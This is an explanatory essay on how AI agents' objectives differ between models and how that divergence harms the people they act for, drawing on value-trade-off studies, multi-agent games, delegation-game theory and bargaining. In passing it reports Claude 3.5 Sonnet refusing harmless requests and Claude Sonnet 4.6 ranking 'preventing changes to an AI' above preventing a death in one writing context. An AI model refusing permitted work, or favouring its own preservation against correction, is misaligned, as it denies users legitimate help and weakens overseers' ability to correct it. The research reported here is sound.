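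A model's forced choices are a poor guide to what will make it work harder. A designer who wants to offer an incentive should test it on the actual task and compare it with no incentive and with a plain instruction to do well. For the seven models that Zhou and Ackerman studied, the instruction would have been far more effective than the incentive.

To predict how an agent will treat other agents, a developer should fit a model to the choices it makes when interacting with them, then test the model's predictions on situations not used to fit it. The bakery's developer could run her purchasing agent through simulated shortages in which she controls the mill and the rival buyers, varying whether they can punish hoarding. If she has told the agent to weigh price and the mill's goodwill equally, she should compare that instruction with the weights its orders imply. An agent that says it values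 goodwill, and even chooses it in a questionnaire, may still buy all the mill's flour during a shortage.

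## How much do the objectives of different models differ?

The bakery's developer can test her own purchasing agent, but a rival bakery may use another company's model, which she can't test as thoroughly. When researchers make models choose between two worthwhile values, the models often choose differently, even when they come from the same developer. Capable models largely agree on broad questions, such as whether saving a life is better than receiving money. Nearly all of this evidence is about what models say or do, and two models can behave differently without having different objectives.

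### Disagreement when values conflict

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) compared twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's conversations with users. For each pair, they had language models write a question that forced a trade-off between the two values. They then added two versions of each question in which the user strongly favored one of the values. This produced over 410,000 questions, of which about 300,000 were distinct enough to draw different responses.

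One question was whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4's response strongly favoured the lower price, while GPT-4.1's emphasised profitability.

To score the responses, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale of possible answers for each value, from 0 (extremely opposed to it) to 6 (extremely in favour). A language model then matched each of the twelve responses to a point on each scale. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the twelve ratings, calculated for each of the two values, and the larger figure counts:

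D = max(SD of ratings for value 1, SD of ratings for value 2)

If six models score 5 on fairness and six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, the threshold that Zhang and colleagues used for high disagreement. If one model scores 6 and the other eleven score 3, the standard deviation is only 0.83, so a single unusual model is not enough to reach the threshold.

At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 questions, and most of the models diverged substantially on over 70,000, nearly a quarter of the total. The researchers designed the questions to provoke disagreement, so these figures are a poor guide to how often models disagree in everyday use.

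Models from the same developer also disagreed. Even after the researchers removed similar questions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini differed by at least three points on 21,953 questions, while Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 9,245.

### Which values do each developer's models favour?

Zhang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4 name the values that set each model's response apart from the others. They sorted the values into 26 categories and counted how often each model expressed them on the high-disagreement questions.

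| Developer | Values its models expressed more often |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ethical responsibility, intellectual integrity |
| OpenAI | Efficiency, professional and technical excellence |
| Google and xAI | Emotional depth, critical thinking |

The paper's list of key findings also groups xAI's Grok with OpenAI's models on efficiency, so Grok's place is less certain. The models did not divide clearly by developer on business effectiveness, personal growth or social equity, although some expressed these values up to 4.5 times as often as others. A purchasing agent's attitude to business may therefore be hard to guess from its developer.

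Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often gave responses that differed greatly from those of the other models. Grok 4 was more likely to fulfil requests that other models treated as harmful, such as a dark comedy routine about suicide. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, sometimes refused requests that others treated as harmless.

The method may have exaggerated some of these differences, because the original values came from Claude's conversations and Claude models did most of the judging. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so their successors may have different profiles.

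### What a specification leaves open

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the written specifications. To train a model on a specification, a developer has people or other models judge responses against it. These judges have to decide which principle takes priority when two conflict, and rely on their own interpretation when the specification does not cover a case.

A modest difference between the judges used in training can become a large difference between models. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but it also restricts dangerous information. Suppose a user asks for information that has both legitimate and harmful uses. If 60% of the judgements in one training run favour answering, then answering earns more reward on average, and training pushes the model towards always answering. If 60% favour refusing in another run, training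 pushes the model towards always refusing.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such gaps by checking five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each response, and the researchers flagged it if a majority rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random questions | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI's models |
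|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one flagged | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All flagged | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

On 17.9% of the questions where five OpenAI models disagreed strongly, all five still complied with the specification, which suggests that it allowed very different answers. In one such case, every model refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways for the user to stay safe.

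The judges flagged all five models on 5.1% of these questions. A wide range of answers should normally include at least one acceptable one, so these cases are more likely to involve a contradiction or an unclear rule. They made up 0.7% of the questions with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most.

On the remaining 77%, at least one model passed and at least one was flagged. Some of these failures may have occurred because training did not reliably teach a clear rule, so gaps in the specification explain only part of the disagreement. In a summary of the work, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in pre-training data and training methods probably contribute too.

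The AI judges often interpreted the specification differently. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in slang, and the model refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the specification allowed the refusal, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the user was entitled to the rewrite. If models like these provided the training signal, the same specification would produce different behaviour depending on which model was the judge.

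Some apparent violations may also occur simply because the rule was not in the version of the specification used to train the model. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points out that outsiders don't know which version a developer used for a given model.

### Differences from training and context

After pre-training on large amounts of text, a model usually learns to imitate example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation then trains it towards responses that people or models prefer. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced models' positions on topics such as abortion through these stages. Supervised fine-tuning largely set the positions, and preference optimisation on two popular datasets barely changed them, though preference data with sharper conflicts between values might have a larger effect. Two developers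 that use the same preference data could therefore end up with models with different positions if their example conversations differ.

The task a model is doing can also change its apparent values. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) used Mazeika and colleagues' forced-choice method with five models and 50 outcomes. They asked each question on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

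The overall ranking of outcomes barely changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. However, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

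Two copies of the same model can make different trade-offs because their users gave them different jobs. A comparison between two models is therefore reliable only if both face the same context, and even then it may not hold in a different one.

### Strategies in groups of up to hundreds of agents

People often give an agent only a general instruction, such as to act in everyone's interest, and leave the details to the model. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how three models interpret such instructions. They used versions of the Public Goods Game, Collective-Risk Dilemma and Common-Pool Resource dilemma in which each player either cooperates or defects.

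The researchers told each model to prioritise either the group or itself. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program, which let the researchers run large groups with little compute. Each model wrote 512 programs per game for each instruction. To profile a program, the researchers ran it against every possible record of cooperation by three opponents over seven rounds. The table shows the average cooperation rates.

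| Model | Instruction | Public Goods | Collective Risk | Common Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Group | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| | Self | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Group | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| | Self | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Group | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| | Self | 9% | 24% | 15% |

The instruction usually mattered more than the model. In the Public Goods Game, it changed Claude's cooperation rate by 60 percentage points, while the rates of the three models' group-minded programs differed by at most 29. But these programs differed in when they cooperated. Gemini's typical program resembled a rule that cooperates only if all three opponents cooperated in the previous round, while Claude's and GPT's were closer to a rule that requires only one to have cooperated. If only one opponent defects, a program following the first rule stops cooperating, while one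 following the second continues.

These averages can mislead because they weight every possible record equally, and three quarters of the records belong to the final round. Gemini's selfish programs cooperated in only 14% of cases in the Public Goods Game, but they cooperated far more than the other models' selfish programs in every round except the last.

This difference affected the results in larger groups. Willis and colleagues had each model's programs play one another in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Gemini's programs kept welfare fairly high in the Public Goods Game even when all of them were selfish, while GPT's came close to the worst possible result when most were selfish. In the Common-Pool Resource dilemma, however, Gemini's group-minded programs did badly in large groups. With 64 players, they achieved only 50% of the possible improvement over the worst outcome, while Claude's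 and GPT's did well. Which model is most cooperative therefore depends on the game and the group size.

The mix of agents can also change as users copy one another. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of higher earners. With groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish agents, depending on the game. Selfish GPT agents made up 65% of the population in the Public Goods Game and 80% in the Collective-Risk Dilemma. The simulation assumed that users care only about payoffs and switch freely, so it is better evidence of pressure toward selfish agents than of what would happen in a real market.

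In another experiment, models chose their moves directly. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed 625 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played a form of the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. An agent received 7 if both players cooperated, 10 if it defected against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. All the agents ran the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with each of nine open models.

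Cooperation levels differed markedly between the nine models, even though the rules and payoffs were identical. The models included Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and versions of both with weakened safety training. These altered versions cooperated at systematically different levels from the originals. Each had the same pre-training as its original, so the differences must have come from later changes. An agent built on a well-known model may therefore behave unexpectedly if its owner has modified it.

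Copies of the same model, by contrast, differed less from one another than people did. On the grid, people's cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with 0.07 for copies of Llama 4. Telling the agents that they were students, or giving them a gender, made little difference.

### Do models become more alike as they improve?

Mazeika and colleagues provide the best-known evidence against large differences. They compared models' fitted utilities for the same 500 outcomes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of utilities are proportional, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposed. The similarity between models rose substantially with their scores on the MMLU exam. They also grouped each model with the four closest to it in exam score and measured how much the group's utilities varied. This variation fell as scores rose, with a correlation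 of −0.976.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pre-training data causes the convergence, but they did not test this. Part of the trend may come from noise. Suppose two models have identical utilities, but the measurements for each include independent noise with the same variance as the utilities. The measured similarity will be about 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If the noise variance falls to one ninth of the utilities' variance, the measured similarity rises to about 0.9, although the utilities have not changed. Since more capable models answer more consistently, we should expect some apparent convergence.

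The near-perfect correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because neighbouring groups share many models. Several of the most capable models, including three large Llama models, were closely related. Still, whatever caused the trend, the most capable models did have similar utilities on this list.

Other studies also find that models agree strongly on particular choices. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compared 23 leading models with people on a fixed set of value conflicts. In the conflicts where most models and most people favoured the same value, 52% to 74% of people chose it, compared with 87% to 99% of the models' answers. In *When Specifications Conflict* (2026), models had to write code when the documentation and the tests conflicted. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the tests 97.1% of the time, and Kimi-K3, from another developer, did so 94.0% of the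 time.

These results are compatible with the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found. When a list of outcomes includes both nuclear war and a coffee mug, almost all capable models will give the same answer to many of the comparisons. Two models can agree on all of these and still disagree about whether a company should charge poor customers less.

Agreement also seems to weaken when models have more freedom to act. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The median correlation between two models' rankings of question types was about 0.79. For rankings of agentic work by industry, it was about 0.5 to 0.6, and several pairs of models had correlations near zero or weakly negative. Each pair's correlation is imprecise because there were only nine industries to rank,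 but the lower agreement across so many pairs is harder to explain by imprecision alone.

Wang and colleagues also gave the models free time. When they could only write, 84% of their essays were contemplative, and many were about memory or attention. With a computer and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. A developer who compared only the essays would have underestimated how differently the models act.

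### Different behaviour or different objectives?

None of these experiments measured a learned objective directly. Zhang and colleagues measured responses, Willis and colleagues measured strategies, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured moves in a game. Mazeika and colleagues measured choices between described outcomes, and Wang and colleagues measured choices between tasks that the models then began.

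Some differences in behaviour clearly have causes other than different objectives. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4 with a separate filter that blocked many biology questions, including a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Claude Sonnet 4 did not have this filter, so the two could respond differently to biology questions even if their objectives were identical. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro fully complied with all 100 requests that involved a conflict of values, while Claude Opus 4.7 fully complied with 35. Opus asked a clarifying question on 60 of the others. This shows that it was more reluctant to choose without further information, but does not show which value it would have favoured.

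Models can also behave differently because their beliefs differ. Gemini's programs may have needed more cooperation from others because the model gave less weight to the group, or because it expected defectors to exploit a more generous strategy. Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether a new context changed a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wanted.

The evidence that comes closest to showing a difference in utilities concerns risk. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) estimated models' preferences from their choices between investments. The models' attitudes to risk differed enough to imply different portfolios. Their choices mostly followed a coherent trade-off between risk and return, so the differences were not just noise. But the models often weighted identical portfolios differently when the researchers changed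 the labels or the order, so some of the apparent differences in utility may depend on presentation.

Researchers could separate objectives from these other causes by using Abels and colleagues' method to compare models that have the same information about their partners. In the bakery example, they would tell each agent exactly how the other will respond to a shortage. If one still hoards and the other doesn't, what they were told about each other can't explain the difference, and differing objectives become a more likely explanation.

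## How does divergence between agents make outcomes worse?

Differences between agents' objectives can help. If one bakery's agent wants rye flour and another's wants wheat, they don't compete for the same sacks. Whether a difference does harm depends on how the agents' objectives relate to each other and to their principals' objectives, and on how well the agents pursue and reconcile their own. Sourbut and colleagues measure each of these factors separately and work out how much the principals can lose when any of them goes wrong.

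### Two cars and two passengers

In a *delegation game*, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Every outcome has two sets of utilities, one for the agents and one for the principals. For example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets a utility of 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's utility by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The passengers are the principals, and they have their own preferences.

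| Car 1 | Car 2 | Cars' utilities | Cars' welfare | Passengers' utilities | Passengers' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and their welfare is 3. If they split up, their welfare would be 4. This is their *maximal welfare*, the highest average that any outcome offers. Their *ideal welfare* is 6, the average if each car got its favourite outcome. No outcome achieves this, because each car wants the autobahn to itself.

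The passengers hardly compete, because both most prefer the outcome in which the first takes the beachfront and the second has the autobahn to himself. Their maximal and ideal welfare are both 5, but the cars achieve 2.5 because they compete for a road that only one of the passengers prefers.

If the first car had its passenger's utilities, it would take the beachfront whenever the second took the autobahn, and the passengers' welfare would be 5. Correcting only the second car would achieve much less, because the first would still take the autobahn. The second would then be indifferent between the two roads, and the passengers' welfare would be 2.5 or 3.

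### Four measures

Utilities have no natural unit, so Sourbut and colleagues rescale them before comparing them. In their experiments, they subtract the average utility from each outcome's utility, then divide by the length of the resulting list (the square root of the sum of its squares). *Individual alignment* compares an agent's rescaled utilities v with its principal's, v̂:

IA = 1 − ½ ‖v̂ − v‖

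The bars stand for the length of the list of differences. A score of 1 means identical preferences and 0 means exactly opposite ones.

The first car's utilities for the four outcomes are 3, 6, 2 and 0, and an invented passenger values the same outcomes at 1, 2, 6 and 4. Subtracting the car's average of 2.75 from each of its utilities leaves 0.25, 3.25, −0.75 and −2.75. This list has a length of 4.33, and dividing by that length gives 0.06, 0.75, −0.17 and −0.64. The same steps give −0.59, −0.33, 0.72 and 0.20 for the passenger. The distance between the two lists is about 1.75, so the alignment score is 1 − 1.75/2, or about 0.13.

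Two unrelated sets of preferences, with a correlation of zero, score about 0.29 on this measure rather than the 0.5 a reader might expect, so a car with a score of 0.13 is working against its passenger more often than not. By the same method, the passengers in the table have scores of 0.24 and 0.90 with their cars. The scores also depend on how length is measured. In a worked example, Sourbut and colleagues use the largest single difference instead, and these two scores become 0.33 and 0.83.

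*Individual capability* is the share of the available utility that an agent obtains, given what the others do:

IC = (utility achieved − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible)

When the second car takes the autobahn, the first gets a utility of 3 if it does the same and 2 if it doesn't. If it chooses the autobahn 90% of the time, it averages 2.9 and has a capability of 0.9. Capability is based on the agent's own utilities, so a more capable agent can serve its principal worse. If the first car picked its road at random, its capability would be 0.5 and its passengers' welfare would average 3.75. At a capability of 1, it always takes the autobahn and their welfare falls to 2.5.

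*Collective alignment* measures how close each agent's preferences are to those of the group:

CA = 1 − Σ (mᵢ / Σmⱼ) ‖g − vᵢ‖

Here mᵢ is the length of agent i's list before rescaling, which represents the strength of its preferences. The group's list g is the sum of the agents' utilities, each with that agent's average subtracted, divided by the total of the mᵢ, so agents with stronger preferences count for more. The score is 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences. It is 0.35 for the two cars and about 0.63 for their passengers.

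The fourth measure, *collective capability*, captures how far the agents improve on what selfish play would give them. It is the number CC for which the agents are sure of a welfare of at least

w_ε + CC × (w_max − w₀)

where w_max is their maximal welfare and w₀ is their welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium. Agents that make mistakes may end up somewhere worse than any equilibrium, and w_ε is the lowest welfare at which agents of their individual capabilities could settle. For two perfectly capable cars, w₀ and w_ε are both 3. If the cars toss a coin before every trip to decide which gets the autobahn, they reach 4 and have a collective capability of 1. If they follow the coin on half their trips and both take the autobahn on the rest, they average 3.5 and have a collective capability of 0.5. The agents could also get there through contracts, conventions or conversation, because the definition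 looks only at the result.

### How much can the principals lose?

The principals' loss is the difference between their maximal welfare and the welfare they get. Sourbut and colleagues prove that

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r(w₀ − w_ε) + r(1 − CC)(w_max − w₀) + R

There are n principals. Mᵢ is the strength of principal i's preferences, and mᵢ is the strength of its agent's. K is a constant that depends on how the lengths are measured. The number r converts the agents' welfare into the principals' units, and it lies between the smallest and largest of the ratios Mᵢ/mᵢ. The table shows the value of each term when both cars take the autobahn.

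| Term | Source of the loss | Two cars |
|---|---|---|
| (4K/n) Σ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) | Agents want something different from their principals | 2.6 |
| r(w₀ − w_ε) | Agents make mistakes in pursuing their own goals | 0 |
| r(1 − CC)(w_max − w₀) | Agents fail to improve on selfish play | 0.65 |
| R | Agents weigh each other's interests differently from how their principals' interests weigh | 0.65 |

The bound totals 3.9, while the passengers actually lose 2.5. They cannot lose more than 3.5 in this game whatever the cars do, so the bound is true but gives them no useful guarantee. It is more useful for showing how the sources of loss combine. Because the terms add up, removing one source leaves the others in place, so a developer who works only on the first term can't promise her customers a good result.

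Collective alignment (CA) affects the bound through R, which is zero when all the agents have the same preferences. Collective alignment also limits the gap between ideal and maximal welfare, which is at most (K/n)(1 − CA) Σmᵢ. In the car example, this limit is 2.4, fairly close to the true gap of 2.

Even when each agent is perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with its principal, the principals can lose almost everything. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent might get 100 for defecting while the other cooperates, 99 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating while the other defects. Both agents defect and get 1 instead of 99, a loss of 98% of the range from worst to best.

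Agents with nearly the same preferences can still end up with a much worse outcome than they could have had. In the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower one. If the numbers differ, the agent who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. If both name 100, either can gain by naming 99 instead, which pays 101. The same reasoning applies at 99 and at every number below it, until both name 2, the only equilibrium. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, yet each gets 2 when both could have had 100. Sourbut and colleagues use a version of this game to show that collective alignment can be arbitrarily close to 1 while the loss approaches the whole range.

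Small mistakes can do just as much damage. Suppose two agents would each get 1 if both played their best strategy. If either strays from it, the other gets 0.010 from the best reply, 0.009 from a slightly worse one and 0 from the worst. If both play the slightly worse strategy, each gets 90% of what is available given the other's choice, so each has a capability of 0.9, but together they lose over 99% of their welfare. A single agent with a capability of 0.9 could never do this badly, because no other agent's mistakes would reduce what was available to it. In many games small mistakes do much less damage, and Sourbut and colleagues give a tighter limit for those in which every near-equilibrium lies close to a true one.

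### Aligned agents with the wrong strength of preference

Principals may still fall short of their maximal welfare even if their agents have perfect individual alignment, individual capability and collective capability.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' utilities | 1, 0 | 0, 1.1 |
| Agents' welfare | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Principals' utilities | 10, 0 | 0, 1.1 |
| Principals' welfare | 5 | 0.55 |

Both agents rank the options exactly as their principals do. They cooperate fully by choosing Y, the option with the higher average for the two agents. Their principals get 0.55 instead of 5 only because the first agent's preference is a tenth as strong as its principal's, while the second agent's matches its principal's in strength.

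Sourbut and colleagues describe such agents as miscalibrated. They prove that perfectly aligned and capable agents always choose an outcome that is *Pareto-optimal* for the principals, meaning that no alternative would help one of them without hurting another. Y is Pareto-optimal because moving to X would leave the second principal worse off by 1.1. Guaranteeing the highest welfare also requires the ratio of the principal's strength of preference to the agent's to be the same for every pair, but here the ratios are 10 and 1.

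A developer could not find this fault by testing the first agent alone, because multiplying all its utilities by ten would not change any of its choices. The strength of its preference matters only when somebody weighs it against another agent's. In a flour shortage, an agent whose bakery will close without a delivery might express no stronger a preference for flour than one whose bakery would only run out of croissants, and both could have passed every individual test.

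Correcting the fault also requires somebody to decide that the first principal's stake really is about ten times the second's, because the mathematics doesn't determine this. In practice, as Sourbut and colleagues note, the weights may come from the principals' instructions or from the rates at which goods exchange, and neither is necessarily fair.

### Simulations and estimates

To check the theory, Sourbut and colleagues generated random delegation games with about ten outcomes each. They held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, averaging the principals' welfare over 25 games at each step. Welfare rose with every measure. The principals' collective alignment limited how high it could go, because agents can do only so much for people who want incompatible things. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in such small games.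 The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the bound grew looser. In another 100,000 simulated games, they found that uneven strengths of preference could reduce the principals' welfare even when the agents were aligned and lost no welfare themselves.

The simulations used random utilities, which are a poor model of a market where every buyer wants the same scarce flour. The results are therefore better evidence that each measure matters than of how much it matters. The simulations also left out randomised strategies, because no available method could find all the near-equilibria of large games that include them.

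Sourbut and colleagues asked how well an observer could estimate the four measures from a sample of outcomes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because the observer only has to compare the agent's and the principal's utilities over the outcomes in her sample. To estimate capability, she has to compare what the agents achieved with what they could have achieved, and she rarely sees the alternatives when the agents are capable. She also can't tell from watching agents together how well each would do alone, or from watching them alone how well they would do together.

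Assuming that all utilities are zero or more and that the observer sees the agents acting both separately and together avoids part of this problem. The lowest welfare she sees the group obtain, divided by the highest, is then an upper limit on its collective capability. This limit can be far above the true value. For example, if two perfectly capable cars have a collective capability of 0, their welfare on any trip may be anywhere between 3 and 4, so the observer can conclude only that their collective capability is at most 0.75.

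The comparison also makes alignment look better than it is, because the observer already knows the agents' utilities. She would have to infer a language model's utilities, and the experiments with forced choices and repeated games produced different results for the same model.

### Agreeing to cooperate but not on what is fair

The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious way to cooperate, but other games often have several, each favouring a different party. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) defines a *bargaining problem* as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria about which the principals disagree.

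Suppose the agents of two bakeries share a delivery van and must agree on a schedule. The early schedule is worth 4 to agent A and 1 to agent B, and the late one is worth 2 to each. If they don't agree, neither bakery gets a delivery and both agents get 0. The early schedule is better by total utility, with 5 instead of 4. The late one is better for whichever agent does worse, giving it 2 instead of 1. A third standard, due to the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the two utilities. By that standard, the best choice is to toss a fair coin between the schedules, which gives the agents 3 and 1.5 on average, with a product of 4.5. Either schedule without the coin toss has a product of 4.

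All three standards are impartial because their results don't depend on which agent is which. This rules out some demands. For example, no impartial standard would select an equilibrium that gives the agents 1 and 11 over one that gives them 15 and 10. But when reasonable standards select different outcomes, two developers can each train a fair-minded agent and still end up with a pair that can't agree. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. By the earlier measure, the van-sharing agents have a collective alignment of about 0.62, compared with 0.35 for the cars, yet they get nothing if A insists on the early schedule and B on the late one.

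Stastny and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2021 with small reinforcement-learning agents. Their experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they predate today's language-model agents, which can at least discuss a disagreement (the next section covers how groups of them behave). The researchers used two training methods known to produce cooperation. In one, each learner considers how its moves will affect what the other learns. In the other, a version of tit-for-tat, an agent follows a cooperative plan chosen by some standard of fairness and punishes a partner that departs from it.

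They then compared agents trained together with agents trained separately. In two social dilemmas, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents usually still cooperated. In two bargaining problems, they did slightly worse than agents trained together when they shared a standard of fairness, and much worse when their standards differed. The scoring can't explain the larger drop, because a pair got full marks for reaching the best outcome by any of the standards in use.

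One of the bargaining games shows how a disagreement over standards can lead one agent to punish another. Two players moved around a grid collecting coins. Their total gain was highest if they always went for the coins that both had to pick up together, but one player benefited more from these. A standard that also counted inequality sometimes allowed the other player to take a coin for itself to make up the difference. Agents trained to maximise the total classified some of these moves as cheating and punished them, although the partner was following an impartial rule.

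As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable standards instead of one. An agent picked again from its set if it detected that its partner was following a different standard, and it punished only behaviour that fit none of the standards in its set. In the other bargaining game, two players repeatedly chose between two options and gained only when their choices matched, but they disagreed about which option was better. Agents with sets of standards failed to coordinate in that game only when their sets had no standard in common.

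However, flexibility can put an agent at a disadvantage, because an agent that accepts either standard ends up following its partner's whenever the partner accepts only one. In the bakery example, each developer can build an agent that insists on the developer's preferred schedule or one that accepts either. Two flexible agents end up on each schedule about half the time.

| | B insists on late | B accepts either |
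|---|---|---|
| **A insists on early** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **A accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If B is flexible, A's developer prefers an agent that insists, because A then gets 4 instead of 3. Likewise, if A is flexible, B's developer prefers an agent that insists, because B then gets 2 instead of 1.5. If both agents insist, both get 0. In the two equilibria, one agent insists and the other is flexible, so A and B get either 4 and 1 or 2 and 2. These are the outcomes the agents originally disagreed over, so the developers face the bargaining problem they hoped their agents would solve. Talking before they build the agents would help, but separate companies might not do so.

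In the experiments, each agent also knew the other's rewards. Agents that had to guess those rewards would find it even harder to tell an honest disagreement from cheating.

### Would capable agents avoid costly conflict?

These agents may have failed because they were not very capable. Sourbut and colleagues prove that individual and collective capability can occur in any combination, but this follows from how they define the two, so it doesn't show that an agent that is very good at pursuing its own goals would in practice be bad at reaching agreements.

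One reason for optimism is that conflict wastes resources, so both sides can gain by avoiding it. Suppose the two bakeries' agents dispute a contract worth 100. Going to court costs each agent 10, and both know that A has a 60% chance of winning. A can then expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a trial, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off. Very capable agents should be good at finding such a settlement. If they disagreed about A's chances, they could agree in advance to be bound by the result of a simulated trial. Because they are software, they could also let each other inspect copies of themselves to prove that they will keep a promise.

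*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) defines costly conflict as an outcome that every agent involved likes less than some other outcome. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, refers to AI with at least broadly human abilities.) The post is part of a series from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between AI systems. The series introduction, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, gives several reasons why capable agents might fight even though they prefer another outcome. Each of these reasons can prevent a settlement of the contract dispute.

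Private information is the most familiar reason that agents fail to settle. Suppose A and B are in a dispute over 100, and a trial would cost each of them 10. Because of evidence only A has seen, A puts its chance of winning at 80%, while B puts it at 50%. A will accept no less than 80 − 10 = 70. B expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a trial, so it will let A have at most 60. A can't close the gap by saying it is confident, because it would say the same thing if it were bluffing. It could show B the evidence, but then B could prepare an answer to it.

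Even when neither agent has secrets, A may be unable to commit to paying a settlement. Suppose the settlement pays B in instalments and A's legal position is improving, so that by next year A would have a 90% chance of winning at trial. B could then expect only 10 − 10 = 0 from a trial, so A could stop paying without fear of being sued. B foresees this and goes to court now, while it can still expect 30 from a trial.

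The ability to make binding commitments would solve that problem, but it can also lead to what the Center calls miscoordination. If A has irrevocably committed to accept no less than 65 and B to concede no more than 55, they will go to court even though both know all the facts. Each may have tried to commit first, hoping to force the other to give way. Incompatible standards of fairness can also cause miscoordination.

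Finally, the agents may have preferences that make conflict attractive. Suppose each agent's utility is its own money minus 1.5 times the other's. A 60–40 settlement is worth 60 − 60 = 0 to A and 40 − 90 = −50 to B, while a trial is worth 50 − 45 = 5 to A and 30 − 75 = −45 to B, so both prefer the trial. No other split would make both prefer to settle, because whatever it added to one agent's utility it would take from the other's. The trial leaves both agents better off by their own standards, but their owners, who care only about money, pay 20 in legal costs. Spite on one side would not have been enough to prevent a settlement here. If only A were spiteful, B would accept 30, and A would rather have 70 than 50 if B gets 30 either way.

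Credible commitment and the disclosure of private information, the optimists' tools, solve the first two problems if the agents have them. According to the Center, adopting these tools may be strategically risky early on, when several powerful systems are competing, and there may be basic limits on how much one complex program can prove to another about what it will do. For example, an agent that inspects a copy of its rival needs some way to know that the copy is genuine. Neither tool is enough on its own to prevent miscoordination or remove spite.

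The reply explains convincingly what could go wrong, but it is weaker as a forecast because it doesn't show how often capable agents would meet these obstacles or fail to overcome them. The Center itself expects people to disagree mostly about how likely and how large such conflicts would be, since few would deny that they are possible.

### Is alignment with one's principal enough?

The prisoner's dilemma shows that two agents can each serve their own principal perfectly and still leave both principals worse off. But a highly capable agent that really wanted what its principal wants might notice a coming conflict, warn her and look for a deal that she would have missed. The Center therefore asks whether alignment, along with the capabilities that would probably come with it, is enough to prevent conflicts that no principal would endorse after careful thought.

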